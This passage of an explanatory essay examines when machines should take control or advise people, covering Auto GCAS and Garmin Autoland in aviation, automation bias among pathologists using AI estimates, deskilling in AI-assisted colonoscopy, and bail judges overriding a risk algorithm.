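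The figures are better evidence that good checklists help than that people improvise badly. The cases that Burian and Barshi counted as well handled had clear procedures that worked as intended, which an emergency without a suitable checklist can hardly have. By that standard, even the Hudson landing might not count as well handled, so the 7% is not a success rate for improvisation. Pilots also chose which incidents to report, and those who died could not report theirs.

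A real estimate would have to include every occasion when a procedure did not fit, whatever happened next. Flight recorders could help find such cases because they also run on uneventful flights. Reviewers would need to classify each decision without knowing the outcome, as doctors in the 2004 hospital trial classified errors without knowing the interns' schedule. They would also have to record how serious each failure was, since a small chance of disaster can outweigh many minor successes.

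The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened if the person had followed the procedure. Simulators can provide an estimate, but only if the crews do not expect the failure and have to diagnose it themselves. To measure a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 100 independent cases of the same kind. For warning systems, they would have to mix simulated attacks with false alarms, then count how often people dismiss an attack and how often they believe a false alarm. Researchers can collect enough cases much more easily in settings where people override a system every day, as judges do with risk scores.

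## Auto GCAS and Autoland: machines that take over from pilots

Petrov and Sullenberger were conscious and had some idea of what was wrong, so they could use their judgement. A fighter pilot who blacks out in a tight turn or a private pilot who collapses at the controls cannot. Engineers have therefore built systems that take over without waiting for consent. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls a fighter jet away from the ground. Autoland, made by the American company Garmin, flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it.

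### The last second and a half

In 2016 a student flying an F-16 blacked out during a turn at more than 8 g, a force over eight times his own weight that drained the blood from his brain. The jet dived from a height of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor, watching from another F-16, kept calling for him to recover, then saw the jet roll upright and climb. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the instructor could not tell whether the student had woken up or Auto GCAS had taken over until they watched the cockpit recording after the flight.

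Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with an onboard terrain map. When it predicts a collision, two arrowheads appear at the sides of the pilot's head-up display, a transparent screen at eye level, and move towards each other. They meet when the pilot has 1.5 seconds left in which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. At that moment the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. The pilot does not have to do anything but can override the manoeuvre, according to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in *Auto GCAS*.

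The limit is in seconds because height alone is a poor measure of danger. A jet flying level at 300 feet over flat ground may be safe, while one diving at 600 miles an hour covers about 1,300 feet in a second and a half.

Earlier systems only warned pilots about the ground and, like TCAS, left the flying to them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was not enough because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly, and other pilots learn to ignore warnings after frequent false alarms.

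### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin announced on 2 December 2026 that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. A decade earlier, the US Air Force had expected it to save 10 lives over the rest of the F-16's service life.

The Air Force Safety Center had already reached a higher figure of 15 people saved by November 2022, including three pilots of the F-22 stealth fighter, according to *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022). Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the F-22 cases as a definite save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot was descending towards the sea at 9,400 feet a minute, heard the system's alert at 1,540 feet and pulled up without further help. The Safety Center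 counted this as a save because the pilot was disoriented and would probably have gone below the minimum altitude or hit the water. Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, and much harder when the pilot was distracted and might have looked up in time.

Crashes in which pilots fly intact aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 deaths, and Auto GCAS could prevent 98% of these crashes, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* by AFRL, the laboratory that developed the system for the Air Force. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But the 98% comes from a study of past accidents and assumes that every aircraft has the system, working and switched on.

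Flight tests support the estimate. The Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If we treat them as independent, the failure rate in those conditions is probably below 0.2%. The tests are weaker evidence of how the system performs when something else on the aircraft has broken. After a Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor, Huang Yang-te, warned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) against assuming, as many people did, that the system would have saved it, because Auto GCAS needs data from the mission computer and cannot act if the computer has failed. A month before the crash, another Taiwanese pilot had blacked out and fallen from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before a wingman's repeated calls woke him.

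The Air Force took a long time to adopt Auto GCAS. According to Shapiro, the system worked by the early 1990s, but officials halted the programme. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel, pilot and physician, found that the earlier analysis had not compared accidents with hours flown. When he included the hours, he found that most deaths in fighters happened because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force started fitting the system in September 2014 and that two more F-16 pilots died in ground collisions before the end of that year.

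### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements, and the system must satisfy them in this order:

1. **Do no harm.** It must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or create a new danger.
2. **Do not impede the pilot.** It must allow low flying, ground attack, air combat and close formation, and act only when a collision would otherwise follow.
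3. **Prevent collisions.**

Ranking the system's purpose last makes sense because a fighter pilot spends much of a mission close to the ground or to other aircraft, where an unexpected 5 g pull-up can ruin an attack or cause an accident. Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off. Suppose one version prevents 98% of ground collisions and never interferes, while another would prevent all of them but sometimes pulls up unnecessarily. If pilots have the second version switched off in more than 2% of the cases where they need it, the first saves more lives.

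This ranking reduces the safety margin, because software that acts only at the last moment leaves little room for error in the map or the aircraft's position.

To find out when an automatic pull-up stops being a nuisance, engineers asked test pilots to fly towards terrain and recover manually when they reached their own limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers measured the time between the pilot's pull-up and the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground, and called it the nuisance budget. The 1.5-second figure comes from this work. In interviews, pilots said that Auto GCAS did not act sooner than they would have.

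Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms mattered most to their trust. The pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work and because it rolls level and pulls up, as they had learned to do themselves. Koltai and colleagues asked test pilots to graph how their trust had changed relative to what they thought the system could do. Most of the 11 who completed the graph started with too little trust and ended with slightly less than they thought the system deserved. Most of the pilots were comfortable with level 7 on a ten-level scale of automation, at which the computer does the whole job and then reports what it did to the person.

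The two papers share most of their authors and probably describe the same 15 pilots, so they are not independent. These pilots had also helped to test the system and may have been unusually favourable towards it. Ordinary pilots also seem to have come to favour it. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, Mark Skoog of NASA described "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of the system's introduction, although he had worked on it and argued for it.

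A system that never interferes with pilots can still change how they fly. Three of the 15 pilots expected Auto GCAS to alter their flying, and one admitted to being more comfortable flying lower with it. The pilots disagreed about the chevrons. Some wanted them on by default, because a pilot who sees a pull-up coming can pull up before the system does. Others feared that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could go. A few pilots risked relying too little on Auto GCAS, because they thought it would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need it.

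### How Autoland works

In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours while its pilots failed to answer controllers. It crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. That accident inspired Autoland, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. The FAA first certified the system in 2020.

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes how it can also start by itself. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the software steadies it and checks whether the pilot responds. If the cabin loses pressure, a separate emergency mode first descends to a lower altitude, and the software then makes the same check. Autoland takes over if the pilot doesn't respond.

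It then keeps the wings level, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while it chooses an airport based on runway size, wind, rain and other factors. It transmits an emergency code and a Mayday call. It waits 25 seconds to give controllers time to move other traffic, then announces "pilot incapacitation" along with its position, the runway and the minutes left until landing. It flies the approach, lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It cannot go around (break off a landing and try again).

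Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades. They carry two or three sets of the important equipment, and regulators want no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Garmin thought this would make Autoland too expensive for small aircraft. It persuaded the regulators to accept a lower standard on the grounds that an aircraft that has lost its pilot would probably crash without it. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has told The Air Current which requirements were relaxed.

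### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet on a flight from Aspen, Colorado, with only its two pilots aboard. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft began an emergency descent, and Autoland took over and landed it safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that Garmin confirmed this was the first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency.

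Neither pilot was incapacitated. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, on why they left Autoland on. According to the operator, they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the pressure had failed. They also could not keep only part of the system on. They monitored the flight and were ready to take over. The statement does not explain why two conscious pilots had not responded to Autoland's check.

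The broadcasts misled people on the ground. The tower controller described the King Air as having no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. One of its pilots had used the emergency frequency to report the loss of pressure, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, but could not switch to another frequency without cancelling Autoland. OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) lists an ABC News headline that repeated the false report of an incapacitated pilot.

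The false message probably did little harm, since controllers would have cleared the runway for any aircraft in such trouble. But Autoland cannot detect whether a pilot is conscious, only that nobody has responded, so an announcement of "no pilot response" would have been accurate.

### Who answers for the landing?

The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that partly incapacitated pilots may use it too, but the Denver crew were not even partly incapacitated. Buffalo River Aviation instead cited the rule that lets a captain depart from any other rule as far as an emergency requires. Some pilots have praised the crew's decision and others have condemned it.

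The lower reliability standard is a good reason for the restriction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autoland fails in one landing in 100, and that healthy crews facing the same emergency fail in one in 1,000. Autoland would save 99 of every 100 flights on which nobody could fly the aircraft. But over 1,000 emergencies with healthy crews, it would cause about nine more accidents than the crews would. Leaving it on would be safer only if the emergency was bad enough to make healthy crews fail in more than one landing in 100.

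The Denver crew had some reason to leave Autoland on. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, and cancelling Autoland would have meant flying by hand in cloud, with ice forming. These reasons became weaker as the flight went on. When Autoland announced that it would land in 19 minutes, the aircraft was two miles from the airport and past the mountains, so the mountains explain why the crew let Autoland continue at first but not why they let it land.

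If the King Air had crashed, The Air Current argues, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for using Autoland, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. They may well have lacked it. The flight manual describes the system only in general terms and omits the fact that it cannot go around, and it is unclear whether any operator has trained pilots to monitor it. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for all phases of flight, asks what information and control a person must have before we can hold them accountable. By that standard, blaming only the crew would have been unfair. Garmin designed Autoland for passengers who could not fly and gave little thought to what a conscious pilot would want from it. Now that one crew has left it on, Garmin and the regulators should expect others to do the same.

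The FAA said it was investigating but does not appear to have published any findings. By mid-October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and Denver was still its only recorded use in an emergency, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). One success is weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

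### When a machine can safely take over

| | Auto GCAS | Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The predicted path leaves 1.5 seconds to avoid the ground | A button, or no response from the pilot after erratic flying or a loss of cabin pressure |
| Duration of control | Seconds | Until the aircraft has stopped on the runway, at least 19 minutes near Denver |
| Override | The pilot can override the pull-up or switch the system off beforehand | The pilot can cancel it, but must then do all the flying |
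| What others are told | Nothing in the 2016 rescue, where the instructor had to check the recording | A Mayday call, "pilot incapacitation", position, runway and landing time |

Both systems have a narrow goal. Auto GCAS only has to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and Autoland only has to land it safely at a suitable airport, which need not be the planned destination. Engineers can therefore specify the whole response in advance and test it many times, which would be impossible for a system that had to deal with any emergency.

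The two systems differ more in how well they can measure the danger. Auto GCAS calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, regardless of whether the pilot has fainted, is disoriented or is looking the wrong way. Autoland has to infer the pilot's condition from a lack of input, and near Denver that inference was wrong.

A takeover also has to leave people better off than if the machine had done nothing. An Auto GCAS pull-up in the last second and a half almost always meets this test. MCAS also had a narrow goal, but it pushed the nose down on a false reading when doing nothing would have been safe. An automatic landing is clearly better than leaving an aircraft with no pilot. If the crew is healthy, the alternative is a manual landing, and nobody yet has the data to say which is safer.

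Garmin has said it will use real activations to improve Autoland. The company could let a conscious crew take back the radio while Autoland keeps flying. But it made the system all-or-nothing partly to stop frightened passengers from interfering, so any control it gives back to pilots would have to be one that a passenger is unlikely to touch by mistake.

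## Pathologists with AI advice: accepting wrong suggestions

Auto GCAS and Autoland take control from the pilot, but most medical AI only advises a doctor, who makes the decision. That protects patients from the AI's mistakes only if the doctor notices them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pathology staff changed a correct judgement to match wrong advice, and whether a deadline made this worse.

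The participants were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one member of staff who was not a doctor. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Pathologists usually do this by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates vary a lot. The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. One method, direct DNA sequencing, needs at least 25%. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below that minimum, the test may give a false negative and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

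The participants first judged the images alone. Two weeks later they judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real program trained on only one of the researchers' three image collections. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

### Right answers that became wrong

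Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it was on the same side of the 25% limit as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, participants switched sides to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all AI-assisted judgements. An earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other areas of medicine.

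The 7% figure understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI was on the wrong side of the limit for five of the 20 images, and that participants working alone had judged those images correctly 80% of the time. Wrong advice could then have misled someone in 112 judgements, and the 38 cases in which it did would be 34% of those.

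On average, however, the estimates were closer to the truth with AI:

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 percentage points | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct answers abandoned for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

With AI and a countdown, participants did slightly better than they had alone with no time limit. The countdown did not make them abandon correct answers more often. The resulting errors were larger under the countdown, but each group had only 19 cases, which varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

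An estimate can move closer to the true figure and still end up on the wrong side of the limit. Suppose the true figure is 27% and a pathologist first estimates 34%, then sees an AI estimate of 14% and settles on 24%. The error shrinks from seven points to three, but the pathologist now wrongly thinks the sample is too poor for the test. Many of the 38 cases were probably more serious, since their average error was almost 24 points.

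The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI. People often give a different estimate when they see the same image again, so some of the 38 changes would probably have happened anyway. Practice may also explain part of the improvement in accuracy, because everyone used the AI in the second round.

### Missing what the machine did not flag

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the system did not flag). The pathology experiment could not measure omissions, because the AI gave an estimate for every image.

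The distinction comes from cockpit research by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues in the 1990s. In a simulator experiment they published in 1998, a message falsely warned airline pilots of an engine fire. Every pilot shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. Most later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over about an hour, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The other half worked without the aid, so the researchers could check whether people would miss the same events without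 automation.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes was not. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking on average that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. People can therefore follow wrong advice even from a system they consider fallible.

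The aid still improved the overall results, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89. As in the pathology experiment, automation reduced the total error but caused some mistakes that people would not have made alone. Automation like this is worth using only if the new mistakes are not much more harmful than the ones it prevents.

### The pull of a number

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates close to a number one has just seen. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

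This is a separate effect from accepting wrong advice, because a number can shift someone's estimate without changing the decision. A pathologist who moves from 60% to 45% after seeing an AI estimate of 30% has not adopted the AI's answer and is still above the 25% limit. Researchers measure the shift as the weight of advice:

(*final estimate* − *first estimate*) / (*advice* − *first estimate*)

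In this example the weight is −15 / −30, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much weight the participants gave their own first estimates and the AI's when combining them. Their own estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight of their own estimates from 0.57 to 0.50.

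Giving the AI's estimate a weight near one half can be reasonable, because it usually contained some information about the tissue, whereas the wheel of fortune contained none about Africa. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best guess is halfway between them. By that standard, people typically move too little towards advice, only about 30% of the way. The problem in the pathology experiment was that participants moved towards the AI's number even when it was less accurate than their own, though they moved less in those cases.

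The figure of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. A pathologist who ignored the AI and looked at the image again would still tend to give a number close to the AI's whenever the AI was about right, and the model would count this as following advice. A comparison group without AI would have shown how much of the shift came from looking again.

More experienced participants moved less towards the AI's advice, as did those who had felt more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident while using the AI moved further towards its advice, but agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, rather than the reverse.

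### Does time pressure increase reliance?

In the pathology experiment, time pressure made pathologists rely slightly more on the AI's advice. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found a similar effect among people searching for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those in a hurry depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

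Hurrying can help because people with plenty of time often overrule good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarises earlier experiments in which unhurried users of a highly reliable aid did worse than the aid alone would have, while hurried users did as well as the aid or better. In the paper's new experiment, which varied the difficulty of the search, time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people needed less help.

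People may also keep following an aid out of habit after the time pressure ends. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, had 72 students work with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who had first worked in a hurry kept following it in a second session, even when they had more time to overrule it. Following such a reliable aid served them well, but the experiment did not test what would happen if the aid became less reliable.

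Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022) got different results with luggage X-rays, which participants could inspect for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. When an automated aid gave advice before the inspection, the shorter time reduced accuracy whether or not people had the aid. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter time reduced accuracy only for people without the aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, but the results concern accuracy and show only that hurried people did not make up for the lost time by following the aid.

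A deadline is also only one source of stress. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf used a standard laboratory stress test, in which volunteers give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of judges. They also varied whether volunteers could earn money. The volunteers then had to learn a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one much more reliable than the other. Stress and money both affected how much they relied on the reliable partner, money more strongly. Neither made much difference to how much they relied on the unreliable one, so stress did not simply make people follow any advice.

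Volunteers took longer to reject the reliable partner's advice than to accept it, and stressed volunteers with money at stake took longest. This may be why people are more likely to accept a machine's advice under a deadline. A person who has to decide within ten seconds may not have time to work out why the advice is wrong.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, looked at workload instead of a deadline. Seventeen military aviators handled four tasks at once in a simulator. They could switch on automation for any task themselves, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. They were more likely to accept the prompt when they felt their workload was high. But the researchers did not control how busy the aviators felt, so something else, such as a difficult moment in the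 task, may have caused both the feeling and the decision.

The aviators used automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, possibly because each five-minute trial was too short for them to notice the difference. Their answers to questionnaires about trust also did not predict how much they used it, which fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

The reliability of automation explains when relying on it more helps, but not why hurried people rely on it more in some experiments than in others. The effort needed to use it explains that better. In the pathology and drone experiments, the advice was already there and accepting it was the quickest way to finish. Operators who have to set up or supervise an automatic controller may find it quicker to do the job themselves, which could explain Bainbridge's opposite observation that operators overrode the computer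 more often when loads were heavy. No experiment described here tested this explanation directly, and none tested people who were short of sleep.

### The effort of checking

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied how much effort it took to reject a suggested figure in an experiment with 2,784 people. Participants checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The figures were labelled on screen as an AI's, although the researchers had prepared them by hand. Half had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the other participants only had to mark it as wrong.

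Participants who had to type rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review for governments of research on AI risks, cites this result as evidence of automation bias. It does not mention that overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% with the extra typing and 66% without, since the extra work also made participants accept more of the correct figures.

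The difficulty of the check mattered far more than the typing. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, which suggests that many of them missed the remaining errors through lack of knowledge rather than lack of motivation.

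Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about AI a week earlier. Those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall even though they also rejected more correct figures. Seeing three wrong figures at the start, rather than three correct ones, had no measurable effect on how participants treated the rest. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, cite research in which early experience of a system strongly shaped later behaviour.

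People paid a small fee to check emissions tables may be less careful than doctors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. The pathology experiment shows that expertise does not eliminate automation bias, although its participants knew that no patient depended on their answers.

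### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

A doctor who cannot do the task unaided cannot check the AI properly. The best-known evidence of doctors losing this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor watches. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

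In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how doctors in Poland performed without the AI after getting used to it. They compared 1,443 unassisted examinations, done by 19 doctors before and after the clinics introduced AI. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though Bengio and colleagues describe it as a drop of 6%.

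Sánchez considers the study only a signal that needs further research. The researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, and each period lasted only three months. Differences between the patients or the seasons could therefore explain some of the fall. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also recommends caution because the study was observational.

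A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. These are the shares of examinations that found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
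|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate afterwards was almost the same as before, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But they had gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

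The trial does not refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, a fall to about 23% is still within the margin of error, and that would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Norwegian researchers also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. In the randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the AI helped mainly with adenomas under 10 mm, including the very smallest, so doctors could have become worse at spotting polyps that small without any change in the Norwegian figures.

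### What reduced the errors

Skitka and colleagues tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Some students learned about automation bias during their training. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are also expected to be aware of this bias. The students who learned about it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training, but missed just as many events that the system did not announce. A warning about bad advice may prompt people to check the advice they get, but nothing prompts them to check when the system gives none.

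Telling students they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce their errors, nor did displaying the word "verify" each time. Working in pairs made no difference either, but the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so the result is weak evidence about a colleague whose only job is to check. Sánchez reports a more recent trial in which wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained to use AI.

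Rieger and Manzey had more success by changing when people saw the advice. Showing it only after people had inspected the X-ray kept time pressure from reducing their accuracy. But in most conditions, people with the aid still did worse than the aid alone, so they must have rejected some correct advice.

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In a trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A remedy that only makes doctors more suspicious of AI could therefore leave patients worse off.

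Another approach is to hide the AI's prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. It reduced the harm from wrong predictions but increased false negatives, where clinicians missed something they should have acted on. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an error of omission.

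Bengio and colleagues also mention reliance drills, in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. A hospital could hold a practice session using old cases with known answers, and give deliberately wrong advice on some of them. It would then learn what share of wrong suggestions its own doctors accept, which the pathologists' 7% does not show. The session would also need to include correct advice, because otherwise a doctor could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

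## Bail judges and risk scores: who should have the last word

The pathologists sometimes gave up a correct answer because an AI disagreed. American bail judges also get advice from an algorithm, but they often reject it. Courts record whether released defendants come back for their hearings, so researchers can measure whether rejecting the advice helps. In one large city, about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

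### The decision and the score

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge does not assess guilt. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a mid-Atlantic city where the law directs judges to release most defendants. Judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, either of which counts as misconduct. They can release a defendant outright, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money or refuse release. Defendants who have to pay usually deposit 10% of the sum, and those who cannot afford the deposit stay in jail.

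The city's algorithm is a points system. Its designers looked at defendants whom judges had released and identified the facts that were associated with missed hearings or new arrests, such as age, earlier convictions, pending charges and being on probation. Each fact adds points, up to a total of 73 for the risk of missing court and 30 for the risk of a new arrest. The software converts each total into a score from 1 to 6. It recommends detention only for defendants who score 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of defendants.

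Judges usually decide before the hearing, based on a written report. The report gives the scores, the facts used to calculate them and some facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as details of the charge, homelessness and signs of mental illness. The hearing generally lasts less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail.

### Estimating outcomes that never happened

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. A judge may override a recommendation without disagreeing about the risk, because some judges want to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released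 the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those people were in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Counting only the released defendants would distort the comparison, because among people with the same score, judges may have detained the most dangerous.

The researchers used the court's rota to get around this problem. Which judge a defendant got was close to random within each shift, so all the judges saw a similar mix of people. For defendants up to a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate, which is the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, where every defendant's outcome would be known. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, who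 were 84.5% of the total. A judge who released 84.5% of defendants therefore did better than the algorithm if their misconduct rate was below 13.8%.

The method depends on that line. Without it, the researchers could only assume the best or the worst about everyone in jail, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. But the line does not have to extend far, because at the lower scores at least one judge usually released everybody. When the researchers extended it only to the most lenient judge and made the assumption about the remaining defendants that most favoured the judges, the share was still 87%.

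### Nine judges in ten

Their main estimate was that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. The main results were the same when Angelova and colleagues published the study in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025.

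The researchers also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked the people to release at random. That figure is much less certain, with a range of about 42% to 97%. It follows from the surprising finding that 15.9% of the defendants whom judges released missed court or were rearrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if everyone had been released.

Out of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, of whom about 132 (16%) committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would have led to an estimated 147 cases, so the 170 detained defendants would have added only about 15, a rate of 9%. The estimate for all defendants could be off by two percentage points either way, which puts the rate among the detained between zero and about a fifth. Even so, there is little sign that these judges were detaining the defendants most likely to commit misconduct.

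The study compares judges who had seen the score with the score alone, so it cannot show how the same judges would have done without the score.

### What the better judges did differently

The results for individual judges were too noisy to rank them, so Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm from the rest. The remaining group is broader than the best 10%, since it includes some judges who may have done slightly worse than the algorithm. On average, the rate of defendant misconduct was 1.5 points below the algorithm's for this group and 3.5 points above it for the other judges.

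Sorting judges by their results guarantees some gap between the groups, but luck does not explain all of it, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and the defendants involved looked similar on the facts the score uses. Experience and political affiliation made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested several characteristics and only this one stood out, so it may be chance.

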